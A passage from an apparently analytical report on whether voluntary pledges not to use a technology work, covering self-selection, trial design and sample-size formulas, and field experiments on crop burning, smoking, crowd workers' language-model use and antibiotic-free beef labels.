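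To correct for self-selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used the fact that firms join the programme but individual plants pollute. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, and when it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Such variables, which affect membership without directly affecting the outcome, are called instruments. The researchers also used a firm's past membership, its membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and the share of other plants in the same branch that belonged to the programme.

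Without the correction, members' plants emitted about 20% more toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee than similar plants outside the programme. With it, the difference shrank to between 3% and 5% and was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Even a 2% reduction would be small compared with the average plant's 6% annual decline. Most of the original gap therefore came from which firms joined. The researchers also looked for plants where the programme might have worked unusually well, and found statistically significant reductions at only about 1% of participating plants.

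The same researchers later analysed 3,278 plants and got a less favourable result for the programme, estimating that membership raised pollution per employee by about 15%. The size of the estimate depends on the sample and the method, but neither analysis supports the claim that Responsible Care reduced pollution in those years. The programme has since changed, making independent certification compulsory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

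### The 33/50 Program and other voluntary schemes

The EPA's 33/50 Program had national targets for cutting toxic releases, but set no targets for individual firms and no penalty for dropping out. The agency wrote to chief executives, and about 1,300 companies agreed to take part. During the programme, releases and transfers of the 17 chemicals it covered fell by 47%.

Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied companies that had joined and compared their factories that had made their own commitments to the EPA with those that had not. This controlled for much of what makes one company keener to join than another. The sample contained 2,034 factories belonging to 197 companies. Bigger polluters were more likely to commit, but a commitment was not associated with the fall in emissions between 1991 and 1995.

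This comparison could understate what the programme achieved, because a company that had promised to cut its emissions might also have cut them at factories that made no separate commitment. An earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which Vidovic and Khanna discuss, also included factories whose parent companies had stayed out, and it did find a significant reduction. But those companies may differ from the ones that joined in other ways, so the larger comparison group doesn't settle whether the pledge caused the reduction.

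Legal requirements can also make a voluntary programme look effective. According to Coglianese and Nash, Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme's apparent benefits in the chemical industry disappeared once she excluded two ozone-depleting substances. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, already required firms to phase those out. An evaluation of a no-use pledge needs a similar check, since a signer may drop a technology because a law requires it or because its supplier has stopped selling it.

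Coglianese and Nash found a similar pattern in other programmes. Participants in the EPA's Strategic Goals Program made most of their gains before it started. The agency's Climate Wise programme seems to have changed members' behaviour for a year or two at most. Studies of Climate Challenge found no difference in emission cuts between participants and non-participants. Firms certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, did somewhat better, but one of the more careful studies found that they spent only about a week less in breach of regulations on average.

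Some of the uncertainty comes from how governments run these schemes. Coglianese and Nash, drawing partly on Coglianese's earlier review with Borck, observe that agencies rarely record how firms performed before a programme begins and rarely have comparable data on firms outside it. Collecting this data at the start would usually be much cheaper than reconstructing it later.

### From cutting pollution to giving up a technology

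These schemes did not ask firms to give up a technology, so their disappointing results do not show that no-use pledges fail. A firm could satisfy Responsible Care's pollution code by setting itself a modest goal, and King and Lenox note that even a scheme to save office paper might have qualified. A farmer who has promised not to inject cows with rBST has much less room for interpretation. A clear promise may be easier to keep and enforce, though it may also attract fewer of the farmers who would have used the product.

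Self-selection is also a problem when judging pledges not to use a technology. In the chemical industry, a difference of about 20% between members and non-members shrank to a few per cent once it was corrected for self-selection, and a no-use pledge could produce an equally misleading gap in either direction. Spillovers are a problem here too, since a pledge may change how buyers or critics treat those who refuse to sign.

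The law required chemical plants to report their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care. Researchers studying no-use pledges usually have worse data, and King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. No comparable register recorded which American dairy farms were using rBST, so a researcher would have had to ask both signers and non-signers, or find another way to observe their use.

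### Offering the pledge at random

An investigator who can decide who is offered the pledge doesn't have to guess how signers differ from everyone else. Suppose the 100 farms in the earlier example were half of a 200-farm trial, chosen by lottery to be offered the pledge, while the other 100 were offered nothing. As before, 60 of the farms offered the pledge sign it, and 20 of those 100 farms use the product. Of the 100 farms that weren't offered the pledge, 26 use the product.

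The intention-to-treat effect compares everyone offered the pledge with everyone not offered it, whether or not they signed:

intention-to-treat effect = adoption in the offered group − adoption in the other group = 20% − 26% = −6 percentage points

Since only 60% of the offered group signed, the investigator can estimate the effect on signers by dividing by that share:

effect on signers = −6 ÷ 0.6 = −10 percentage points

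The lottery can also be used to estimate *c*. In the offered group, 16 of the 40 farms that declined use the product. The other group should also contain about 40 farms that would have declined, including about 16 users. That leaves about 10 users among the 60 farms that would have signed, so *c* is about 17%.

Comparing the two whole groups requires only that the lottery is fair and that the offer doesn't affect farms in the other group. Dividing by the share of signers also requires that nobody in the group without the offer can sign, and that the offer has no effect on farms that turn it down. If being asked makes some farmers more suspicious of the product even though they refuse to sign, the −6 still correctly estimates the offer's effect, but the −10 overstates the effect of signing.

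The trial is most likely to fail because farmers talk to their neighbours. If farms that were not offered the pledge also give up the product, the trial will underestimate the effect. Leakage through lower prices is harder to detect because it reaches every farm in the market, including those in the comparison group. The investigator could avoid much of this by running the lottery between whole districts with separate markets, but would then have far fewer units to compare.

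### How many farms a trial needs

The estimates of −6 and −10 points match the true effects because the example was built that way. A real trial with 100 farms in each group could not establish that the pledge had any effect. The usual test divides the difference in adoption by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) × 2/*m*]

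Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the adoption rates without and with the offer, *p̄* is their average and *m* is the number of farms in each group. With rates of 26% and 20%, the standard error is just under 6 percentage points and *z* is about 1.0, below the roughly 1.96 that researchers conventionally require. If the pledge did nothing, about 31% of such trials would still show a difference at least this large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the offer runs from a reduction of almost 18 points to an increase of almost 6.

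The investigator should therefore decide how many farms to recruit before starting. A common aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the expected effect is real. The number needed in each group is approximately:

*m* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

By this calculation, a trial comparing rates of 26% and 20% needs about 770 farms in each group, or 1,540 altogether. With 100 in each, it would have about a 17% chance of detecting the effect. A significant result would also overstate the effect, because the difference would have to be nearly 12 points to reach significance, about twice the true difference of 6 points. If researchers publish only significant results, a collection of small trials can make a pledge with a modest effect seem more effective than it is.

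A trial needs many more farms when few of them sign. If 30% of farms signed instead of 60%, and the effect on signers was still 10 points, offering the pledge would lower overall adoption by only 3 points, and the trial would need about 3,200 farms in each group. Persuading more farms to sign may therefore improve a trial more than adding farms to it, as long as the extra signers respond as strongly as the others.

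Another design first asks which farms are willing to sign, then uses a lottery to decide which of them may sign now and which must wait. In the example, adoption among willing farms would be 17% without the pledge and 7% with it. Detecting that difference would take about 160 willing farms in each group, which would mean approaching about 530 farms. This design can't measure the effect on farms that refuse. Farmers on the waiting list may also behave as if they had already signed, which would hide part of the effect.

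A trial that assigns whole cooperatives needs more farms than one that assigns farms individually, because members of the same cooperative tend to resemble each other. Researchers therefore multiply the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of farms in each cooperative and *ρ* measures how similar they are. With 50 farms in each cooperative and a modest *ρ* of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45, and each group would need about 2,700 farms, or 53 cooperatives.

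### Estimating the effect without a lottery

Most pledges begin without a trial, and the investigator arrives later. If records of use exist from before the pledge, one option is to compare how adoption changed among signers and among non-signers. This method is called difference-in-differences:

effect on signers = (signers after − signers before) − (non-signers after − non-signers before)

A difference-in-differences analysis compares the change in adoption among signers with the change among non-signers, which removes any difference between the groups that stays constant. The analysis is valid only if adoption in both groups would have changed by the same number of percentage points without the pledge. That is doubtful for a new technology, because people who dislike it tend to adopt it more slowly.

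Suppose that before the pledge 8 of the 60 signers and 12 of the 40 non-signers in the example were using the product. Signers' adoption then fell from 13% to 7%, while non-signers' rose from 30% to 40%. The formula gives an effect of about −17 points. The true effect was −10 points, because without the pledge the number of signers using the product would have risen only from 8 to 10. Several years of earlier records would help to show whether adoption had been changing similarly in the two groups, but couldn't prove that it would have continued to do so.

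If there are no earlier records, the investigator can match each signer with a non-signer that resembles it. The effect is then the average difference within the pairs:

effect on signers = average of (signer's adoption − matched non-signer's adoption)

In the example, suppose that 50 of the signers had small herds and 10 had large ones, while 10 of the non-signers had small herds and 30 had large ones. Without the pledge, 10% of small farms and 50% of large farms would have used the product, among signers and non-signers alike. We can observe these rates in the non-signers because the pledge did not affect them. At these rates, 10 of the 60 signers would have used the product without the pledge, which is the correct *c*, so the estimated effect is −10 points.

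Matching works here because signers and non-signers differ only in herd size. But suppose that the large farms that signed included several whose owners disliked the hormone, so that without the pledge only 3 of the 10, rather than 5, would have used it. The pledge would then have lowered signers' adoption by under 7 points, but matching on herd size would still give 10. Measured characteristics can leave much of adoption unexplained. The model that Stefanides and Tauer fitted to farms' size, yield, equipment and operators was wrong about whether 59 of 211 farms used the hormone in 1994. Matching also fails if nearly everyone signs, as in Wisconsin by 2019, because there are too few non-signers to match.

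An instrument, such as those in the Responsible Care study, can deal with differences that nobody has measured. In the simplest case, the instrument divides people into two groups, one of which is more likely to sign:

effect = difference in adoption between the groups ÷ difference in the share who signed

The random offer is an instrument of this kind, with differences of −6 points in use and 60 points in signing. Without a lottery, an investigator might use whether a farm's nearest dairy plant asked for affidavits. The estimate applies to farms that signed because the plant asked them to, and it is valid only if the request affected hormone use solely through signing. This condition could fail if plants asked for affidavits mainly in districts where few farmers wanted the hormone.

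Small errors become large if the instrument has little influence on signing. If farms near the plants that ask are only 5 points more likely to sign, a 1-point difference in adoption that has nothing to do with the pledge will look like a 20-point effect. The instruments in the Responsible Care study predicted membership strongly, but a strong instrument may still be invalid. Past membership is the least convincing instrument, since whatever led a firm to join last year may still affect how much it pollutes. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger checked whether their instruments were consistent with one another and acknowledge that no test can prove an instrument valid.

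Correcting for self-selection can also move an estimate in an unexpected direction, so an investigator who guesses at the correction may adjust the figure the wrong way. Stefanides and Tauer estimated how much extra milk cows produced with the hormone rBST. They expected a simple comparison to exaggerate the effect because better farms were more likely to use the hormone. But when they replaced actual use with the use their model predicted, the estimate rose from about 1,000 to 1,130 pounds of milk per cow a year.

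### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

After matching farms in pairs, an investigator can use a method developed by the statistician Paul Rosenbaum to estimate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result. The method uses a number, Γ (gamma), which is the largest factor by which a hidden trait could make one farm's odds of signing greater than those of its match. A Γ of 1 means the matched farms were equally likely to sign, while a Γ of 2 means one may have had twice the odds of the other.

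Only pairs in which exactly one farm uses the product are informative. Suppose that there are 20 such pairs, and that the non-signer is the user in 16 of them. If the pledge has no effect and no hidden trait exists, each pair is like a coin toss, and a result of 16 or more out of 20 has a probability of about 0.6%. That looks like strong evidence for the pledge. With a hidden trait, the probability that the non-signer is the user in any one pair could be as high as:

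Γ ÷ (1 + Γ)

The worst case is a trait that almost perfectly predicts who uses the product. If such a trait raises the odds of signing by half (Γ = 1.5), the chance of 16 or more rises to about 5%, which could be enough to make the result unconvincing. If it doubles the odds (Γ = 2), the chance rises to about 15%. The calculation doesn't show whether such a trait exists, so the investigator has to judge that from knowledge of the signers.

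Dislike of rBST is the obvious trait that could lead farmers both to sign a pledge and to avoid the hormone. Many California farmers had rejected it years before it went on sale, and their odds of signing could easily have been several times those of an undecided neighbour with a similar herd. Even if, in every one of the 20 pairs, only the non-signer had used rBST, a trait that raised the odds of signing about sixfold could account for the result.

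## What holds signers to their word: payment, reputation and penalty

Signers who would gain from using a technology need some reason to abstain, such as a payment, fear of a penalty or reluctance to break a promise. Randomised experiments on crop burning, smoking, language models and exams have varied these reasons. None tests a typical no-use pledge, but they compare people who had promised, or been asked, to abstain with similar people who had not.

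### When keeping the promise pays

A signer has reason to keep a pledge if:

*G* < *q* × *F* + *B* + *D*

*G* is the gain from using the technology, *q* is the chance that someone detects the breach, and *F* is the penalty that follows, including lost customers and a damaged reputation. *B* is the payment the signer would lose by using the technology. *D* is the signer's dislike of breaking a promise, expressed in money.

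Suppose a farmer who has signed a pledge would gain $60 a cow by using the product. The chance of detection is 10%, and detection would cost the farmer $200 a cow in lost sales, so the expected loss is $20 a cow. The bonus for abstaining is $30 a cow, and the farmer would pay $5 a cow to avoid feeling dishonest. Abstaining is therefore worth $55 a cow, less than the $60 gain, so the farmer uses the product. If the chance of detection rises to 15%, abstaining is worth $65 a cow and the farmer abstains.

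This calculation assumes that farmers must prove they have abstained before they receive the bonus. A dairy that can't detect a hormone in milk has to pay its premium on the farmer's word, and a farmer who cheats then loses the premium only if caught. The condition becomes:

*G* < *q* × (*F* + *B*) + *D*

With a 10% chance of detection, the same farmer's incentive to abstain is now only 0.1 × $230 + $5 = $28. The bonus accounts for $3 of that, although it still costs the buyer $30 per cow. It also gives dishonest farmers a reason to sign, since they can collect the bonus while still using the product.

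Signers must also believe the payment will arrive. A farmer who thinks there is an even chance of receiving $30 will treat it as about $15.

### Paying Indian farmers not to burn their fields

Farmers in the Indian state of Punjab have little time between harvesting rice and sowing wheat, and many clear their fields by burning the stalks. The smoke drifts as far as New Delhi. A court banned the practice in 2015, but the authorities enforce the ban weakly, so most farmers have little fear of a fine.

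*Money (Not) to Burn* (Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether contracts could persuade these farmers to stop. The trial covered 1,668 farmers in 171 villages during the 2019 rice season. The researchers chose farmers who were likely to burn, judging by the equipment they had used the year before, and assigned each village at random to one of three groups. Farmers in 51 villages received no offer. In 58 villages they could sign a standard contract, which paid them only after an inspector confirmed that they had burned nothing. In the other 62, the contract paid part of the money a few days after signing and the rest after inspection.

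Farmers who signed the contract agreed not to burn any rice plot and to telephone for an inspection before sowing the next crop. Inspectors looked for ash and scorched straw, and a farmer who had burned even one plot lost the entire conditional payment. There was no other penalty. The contract ruled out legal action, and farmers who burned could keep any upfront payment. The staff who offered the contract told farmers, "By signing you are only giving yourself a chance to win money."

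About 72% of the farmers in both contract groups signed, but far fewer proved that they had kept the agreement. Farmers who had no contract, or who never asked for an inspection, might also have avoided burning, so the researchers used satellite images to estimate how many farmers in each group had burned nothing. The table shows the results for the four versions of the contract.

| Rupees per acre paid upfront | Rupees per acre paid after inspection | Farmers who signed | Farmers who proved they had not burned | Estimated change in farmers burning nothing, compared with no offer |
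|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 74% | 7% | +1 point |
| 0 | 1,600 | 71% | 10% | +4 points |
| 200 | 600 | 74% | 18% | +6 points |
| 400 | 400 | 70% | 19% | +9 points |

The standard contracts had no detectable effect. According to the satellite estimates, about 10% of the farmers offered one burned nothing, against 9% of those offered no contract. Jack and colleagues conclude that the money went entirely to farmers who would not have burned anyway. The trial was too small to confirm this, because the 95% confidence interval for the two standard contracts together runs from a 4-percentage-point fall in the share of farmers who burned nothing to an 8-point rise.

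Contracts with an upfront payment raised that share by about 8 percentage points (interval roughly 1 to 14), but about 84% of the farmers offered them still burned at least one plot.

The size of the payment explains part of this. Renting a baler, which gathers the stalks into bundles, cost around 1,000 rupees an acre, and clearing the field with other machines cost about 3,000. A payment of 800 rupees didn't cover even the baler. A payment of 1,600 rupees did, yet only one in ten of the farmers who could have earned it proved compliance, so rent was evidently not the only obstacle. Farmers told the researchers that burning let them sow sooner and gave them better yields, and they had to arrange the inspection themselves.

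Paying part of the money upfront worked better, which is harder to explain. Farmers kept the upfront part even if they burned, so they had less to lose by burning, and the condition above predicts that more of them would. Jack and colleagues had expected upfront payment to help by convincing farmers that the rest of the money would come and by giving them cash to rent machinery, but neither explanation fits the results well.

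In a telephone survey the following June, 85% of signers with the standard contract said they had trusted the payment to arrive. The share was 7 points higher among signers who had received money upfront. If these shares are taken as the farmers' estimate of their chance of being paid, the 800-rupee standard contract was worth about 680 rupees an acre to a farmer who didn't burn. The remaining payment under the upfront contracts was worth at most about 550, so greater trust did not make up for the smaller reward. The upfront money also covered less than half the cost of renting a baler, and farmers in both groups were about equally likely to say that a shortage of cash had affected their decision.

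Being paid upfront may have made some farmers feel more obliged to keep the agreement, which would mean that the payment raised *D*. The trial did not test this. If the explanation is right, a payer can strengthen a promise by paying before the signer has kept it, but will also pay many signers who then break it. Including those payments, the upfront contracts cost about 4,050 rupees, or $51, for each acre that farmers would otherwise have burned.

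### A deposit that smokers could lose

The Indian contracts offered farmers a reward but did not penalize those who burned. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a promise to quit smoking that carried a penalty. Cigarettes are a product rather than a technology, and the smokers who signed wanted help keeping the promise for their own sake. A company that signs a pledge under public pressure may not want such help.

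Staff from a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao recruited 2,000 smokers in the street. They randomly offered 781 of them a contract and 603 a set of pocket cards with pictures of the harm that smoking does. The other 616 received neither, though everyone got a leaflet on how to quit. A smoker who signed the contract opened a savings account with at least 50 pesos, about $1, and could add money but not withdraw it for six months. The smoker then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. The bank returned the savings if the smoker passed and gave them to charity otherwise. A bank employee also visited most signers every week to collect deposits.

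Only 83 people signed, or 11% of those offered the contract. Signers were keener to quit: 74% had said beforehand that they would do so within six months, compared with 48% of those who declined. By the end of the contract, the average signer had deposited about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

The main measure was a surprise test after 12 months, when the bank had already returned or given away the deposits and nobody had a reason to cheat. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those offered nothing, depending on how the researchers treated people who took no test. The pass rate without the offer was between 9% and 15%, so the offer raised it by more than a third. The picture cards had no significant effect.

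Most signers still broke their promise. At six months, 54 of the 83 failed the test or did not take it, and lost their savings. They had deposited about 280 pesos on average, compared with about 1,080 for those who passed. Larger deposits may have motivated smokers to abstain, but smokers who were already succeeding also had more reason to keep adding money. Because signers chose how much to deposit, those who expected to fail could keep their penalty small.

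Some of the effect wore off when the penalty ended. Of the 29 signers who passed at six months, 15 failed at 12 months. Another signer, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, stayed off them for a year. She told the researchers that fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse while the programme lasted, but she started smoking again soon after the year ended.

The signers' own results are another reason to treat the estimated effect with caution. Dividing the smallest estimate, 3.4 percentage points, by the share who signed gives an effect of about 32 points on signers. But only 21 of the 83 signers, or 25%, passed the test at 12 months, so the contract can't have raised their pass rate by 32 points. Either the offer also led some smokers who declined it to quit, a possibility Giné and colleagues raise, or chance made the estimate too large.

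The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the money. The weekly visits reminded signers of their promise and may have made them embarrassed to smell of smoke. Smokers liked the visits, or at least the convenience, since 12% signed when the bank offered to collect deposits and only 4% when it did not. The most useful comparison for judging pledges would have been a group that signed a promise without a deposit, but the experiment had no such group. Two of the researchers disclosed ties to stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online.

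### Asking crowd workers not to use language models

Crowd workers do small paid tasks over the internet, such as labelling pictures or answering surveys. Researchers often hire them to learn what people think or write, so answers produced by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can spoil the data. But using one saves the workers time. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33 to 46% of the workers who summarised a text for them on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model.

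*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes a follow-up experiment in July 2023 that tested whether asking workers not to use language models made a difference. The researchers paid 720 people on another platform, Prolific, to summarise the abstract of a medical paper. Some received no instruction about language models, others were asked indirectly, through a request to write in their own words, and others were asked directly not to use ChatGPT or similar tools and warned that the researchers would be monitoring for them. None of the workers signed a pledge.

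The researchers also varied how easy it was to cheat. They showed some workers the abstract as an image, which kept them from copying the text, and disabled copying and pasting for others. Combining the three kinds of instruction with the three levels of difficulty gave nine groups of about 80 people. The table shows the share of each group that used a language model, as estimated by a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries.

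| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | No copying and pasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Without an obstacle, the direct request lowered estimated use by less than 4 percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Averaged over all three columns, it lowered use by about 6 points, an effect that was statistically significant in the researchers' combined analysis. The indirect request had no significant effect. Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut use by over 40%, but about one worker in six still used a language model.

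The obstacles worked by reducing the gain from cheating, because a worker who has to retype a text saves less time. They would probably work less well today. Veselovsky and colleagues noted that chatbots were already starting to read images, and warned that their estimates would soon be out of date.

The direct request had a much larger effect on what workers admitted. Where there was no obstacle, the share who said they had used a language model fell from 15.8% without a request to 3.0% with one. That is a drop of four fifths, whereas the classifier's estimates imply a drop of about an eighth. Workers who had ignored a direct request seem to have been less willing to admit use, even though the researchers told them that an honest answer would not affect their pay. Evaluating a pledge by signers' own reports could likewise overstate its effect, because signing gives people a new reason to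 hide their use.

The request had a downside for those who complied. Among summaries that the program classed as human-written, those written after a direct request contained fewer key words from the original text. Someone who abstains from a useful tool may do worse work, and that loss is part of *G*.

### Does a signature change anything by itself?

Some people who promote pledges expect the promise itself to change behaviour, because most people dislike breaking their word. They think *D* in the condition is large. Sceptics think *D* is close to zero and that signers respond only to what they stand to gain or lose.

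Exams are a convenient place to test pledges that carry no new penalty, because many colleges already ask students to acknowledge a statement of academic honesty. For *Do academic honesty statements work?*, Alm, Button and colleagues (2026) randomly chose which college students received such a statement. They found no statistically significant difference in exam performance between students who received one and those who didn't, and concluded that the statements are unlikely to be a reliable tool against cheating.

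The experiment was about cheating in general, not the use of AI, and it measured cheating only indirectly. If a statement cut the share of students who cheat from 20% to 10%, and cheating added five marks to a student's score, the average score would fall by only half a mark. A moderate effect on cheating could therefore go undetected. In some laboratory experiments, people who pledged to be honest before a task cheated less, but in others signing a form made no difference.

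The Indian trial also suggests that a signature is a poor guide to behaviour. The standard contract came with a payment, and nearly three quarters of the farmers who were offered it signed, yet the offer had no detectable effect on burning. But the trial was a poor test of a solemn promise, because staff had told farmers that there was no harm in signing and then burning. A farmer who swears an affidavit before a notary may feel more strongly bound.

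Some results are also hard to explain by stakes alone. Indian farmers who had less to lose by burning were more likely to keep the agreement, and two thirds of the Filipino signers failed even though failure cost them their savings. The crowd workers' response to the direct request fits either view. They may have respected the researchers' wishes, or they may have feared the consequences of being caught, since the request came with a warning about monitoring.

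Together, the experiments suggest that a promise alone has at most a small effect when signers would gain much from breaking it. A more decisive experiment would randomly assign people to four groups: signature only, payment or penalty only, both, or neither. Comparing the signature-only group with the group that had neither would measure the effect of the promise itself, and comparing all four would show whether a signature makes a payment or penalty work better.

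### Reputation and the threat of a law

Companies rarely take part in experiments on keeping promises, so the evidence on what holds them to their word comes mostly from case studies. *Scoping Review of Evaluations of Voluntary Agreements Between Government and Business* (Bryden, Petticrew and colleagues, 2012) examined 47 papers on 36 agreements, most of which asked companies for environmental improvements rather than to give up a technology. It concluded that agreements with appreciable sanctions, or with credible monitoring and publicity, appeared more likely to be effective.

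A company's reputation suffers only if outsiders learn of a breach and care about it. In one Japanese city, officials privately warned a company the first time it broke an environmental agreement and announced the breach publicly the second time. Serious breaches could also affect the renewal of its operating licence. About 80 officials supported the agreement, and some of them visited the companies to check that they were complying. The French government said it was collecting data on companies that had agreed to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer. It never published the data, so customers and campaigners could not tell which companies deserved blame.

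Vague wording protects companies in much the same way. A Swedish official expected the risk of bad publicity to hold companies to an energy-saving agreement, but its targets were so loosely defined that evaluators found it almost impossible to judge whether it had worked. Even a signer who promises not to use a particular technology can argue about what counts as use.

Reputation can also fail as a reward. In 1999 the mayor of Tucson, Arizona, invited local businesses to pledge to pay a living wage, in return for a logo and a place on a public list. Only 111 of 18,632 eligible businesses joined, and 99.4% of their employees already earned that wage. The list never appeared, and many of the businesses complained about the lack of publicity.

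The threat of a law or tax can be much stronger. Belgium's battery industry agreed in 1997 to collect and recycle used batteries to avoid a new environmental tax. If the industry missed its targets, the tax would apply to all batteries the following year, and the companies would also pay a fine. About 90% of producers and distributors took part, and they always met or nearly met the targets. In Britain, companies that joined energy-saving agreements received an 80% discount on a new energy tax and would lose the discount for at least two years if they failed to comply. Every eligible industry joined, and 88% of participants complied in the first period.

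These results don't prove that the sanctions caused the improvement. Governments may attach strong penalties to the problems they care most about, or set targets that companies can easily reach. In an earlier British energy efficiency agreement, signed in 1997, the chemical industry measured its progress from 1990 and had already achieved half its target before the agreement started. Few of the evaluations that Bryden and colleagues reviewed estimated what companies would have done without an agreement. One exception, a modelling study in Denmark, found that an energy agreement backed by a tax discount probably saved more energy than charging companies the full tax would have.

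A threatened law is also a weak reason for any single company to keep its promise, because the law would apply to every company, including those that kept theirs. Suppose that 100 companies sign a pledge to avoid a law that would cost each of them $1 million. If one company's breach raises the chance of the law by 1 percentage point, the breach adds only $10,000 to that company's expected costs, so it still comes out ahead if it gains $50,000 from using the technology. If all 100 companies reason this way, they bring about a law that costs each of them 20 times what it gained. A penalty that applies only to the company that broke its promise, such as the loss of a tax discount, avoids this problem.

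The threat of legislation also loses its effect if companies stop believing it. Alcohol producers in the United Kingdom agreed in 2007 to put health information on their labels. By 2009 only 15% of labels met the agreed standard, against a target of 50%, partly because some major producers had not joined. In a government consultation the next year, the vast majority of respondents favoured a legal requirement if progress remained slow. The UK's four administrations could not agree on one and postponed legislation in favour of a stronger voluntary scheme. Companies that had ignored the first agreement avoided the cost of new labels and still faced no legal requirement.

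### Rivals who don't sign

Competition can make a pledge no longer worth keeping. Suppose a company would save $50,000 a year by using a technology that all its rivals avoid, but the expected penalty and its other reasons to abstain are worth $80,000, so it keeps its pledge. If a rival that has not signed then uses the technology to cut prices, abstaining may also cost the company $70,000 in lost sales. Using the technology would then be worth $120,000, more than the $80,000 in reasons to abstain, and the company would have reason to break or leave the pledge even though the penalty hasn't changed.

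Smokers and students face less of this competitive pressure. One person's smoking does not increase what another gains by smoking, although a student graded against classmates may worry about those who cheat. Among companies, the pressure makes broad membership valuable. The Belgian agreement covered 95 to 98% of batteries sold in the country, so participants had little to fear from cheaper competitors outside it.

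Stricter terms can reduce the number of companies that sign. When Denmark cut the tax discount for companies in its energy agreement and tightened their obligations, participation fell, and it recovered when the government raised the discount again. A heavier penalty may keep the remaining signers to their word but drive away the companies with the most to gain from the technology. Those companies can then undercut the signers, who would need an even larger payment or penalty to keep abstaining.

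## Finding out how many signers break the promise

A penalty deters only breaches that somebody can detect, and the number of signers caught rarely equals the number who broke the promise. Dairies had no practical way to test milk for the hormone rBST. Investigators can test cattle for traces of antibiotics and check writing for signs of a language model, but such tests miss some breaches and may wrongly flag honest signers. An investigator who knows a test's rates of both errors can still estimate the breach rate from the results. Where no test exists, investigators can only ask signers in a way that makes it safe to answer honestly.

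### Cattle sold as raised without antibiotics

Shoppers pay extra for beef labelled "Raised Without Antibiotics". To use the label, producers send the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) a description of their controls, a plan for keeping treated animals apart, and a signed affidavit on how they raised the animals, according to CIDRAP's *Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*. They may give antibiotics to a sick animal, but they break the promise if they then sell it under the label.

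Price, Rogers and Lo (2022), in *Policy reforms for antibiotic use claims in livestock*, reported antibiotics in some cattle labelled "Raised Without Antibiotics". In 2021, the researchers worked with a testing company, Food ID, to collect urine from animals going to slaughter. They tested 699 cattle from 312 lots, which held 38,219 animals (EcoWatch, *Some ‘Raised Without Antibiotics’ Labels ‘Lack Integrity,’ Study Suggests*). The lots came from 33 feedyards, where cattle are fattened before slaughter. At 42% of the feedyards, at least one animal tested positive. Lots with at least one positive test contained about 15% of the labelled cattle processed during the study (George Washington University, *USDA Releases Updated Guidelines to Strengthen Meat and Poultry Guidelines*).

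Neither percentage is a breach rate. The 15% includes every animal in a lot with a positive test, but the researchers tested only about two animals per lot, and the average lot held about 120. A lot that tested positive might have contained only one treated steer, included by mistake. A lot without a positive test may also have contained treated animals. If 10% of a lot's animals carried residues, two tests would miss them all 81% of the time. If the whole lot had received antibiotics in its feed, either test would probably have found them. Testing two animals is therefore much better at detecting mass treatment than occasional treatment, and the share of cattle that had received antibiotics could be above or below 15%.

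The feedyard figure depends heavily on how many animals the researchers tested at each feedyard, which averaged 21. If about 2.6% of all animals tested positive, spread evenly across feedyards, 42% of feedyards with 21 tests each would have at least one positive. False positives add up in the same way. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of untreated animals, about 19% of feedyards that had kept the promise would still have a positive result.

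A confirmed positive shows that a treated animal was sold under the label, but not why. A feedyard may have lied, mixed up its animals or feed, or bought cattle that someone else had treated. A negative result shows only that the urine contained no detectable residue that day, so an animal treated months earlier could pass. All the samples came from a single slaughter facility, according to CIDRAP's *USDA says it will review, strengthen antibiotic use claims on meat labels*, and that facility's suppliers may not be typical.

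Price thought most producers appeared to be keeping the promise. But in George Washington University's *Research Shows ‘Raised without Antibiotics’ Label Claim in Beef Cattle Lacks Integrity*, he advised shoppers not to rely on the labels until the USDA verified them or retailers gave up "their safe harbor of ignorance". A retailer that doesn't test its beef can charge the higher price without learning of any breaches. The USDA already tested roughly 7,000 animals a year for antibiotic residues in meat, which critics thought was not enough. It has since announced a review of antibiotic claims and released updated guidelines for meat and poultry labels.

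### Correcting for a test's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of real users that a test catches, and specificity is the share of non-users that it correctly clears. If an investigator tests a random sample of signers, the positives consist of the users it catches and the non-users it wrongly flags:

positive share = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the true breach rate:

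true rate = (positive share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 15% of signers test positive, and the test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The estimated share of signers who broke the promise is (0.15 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.79, or about 17.7%. Among 1,000 signers, about 177 would have broken the promise. The test would catch 142 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the other 823, for a total of 150 positives.

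The table shows how the estimate changes if the investigator is wrong about the test.

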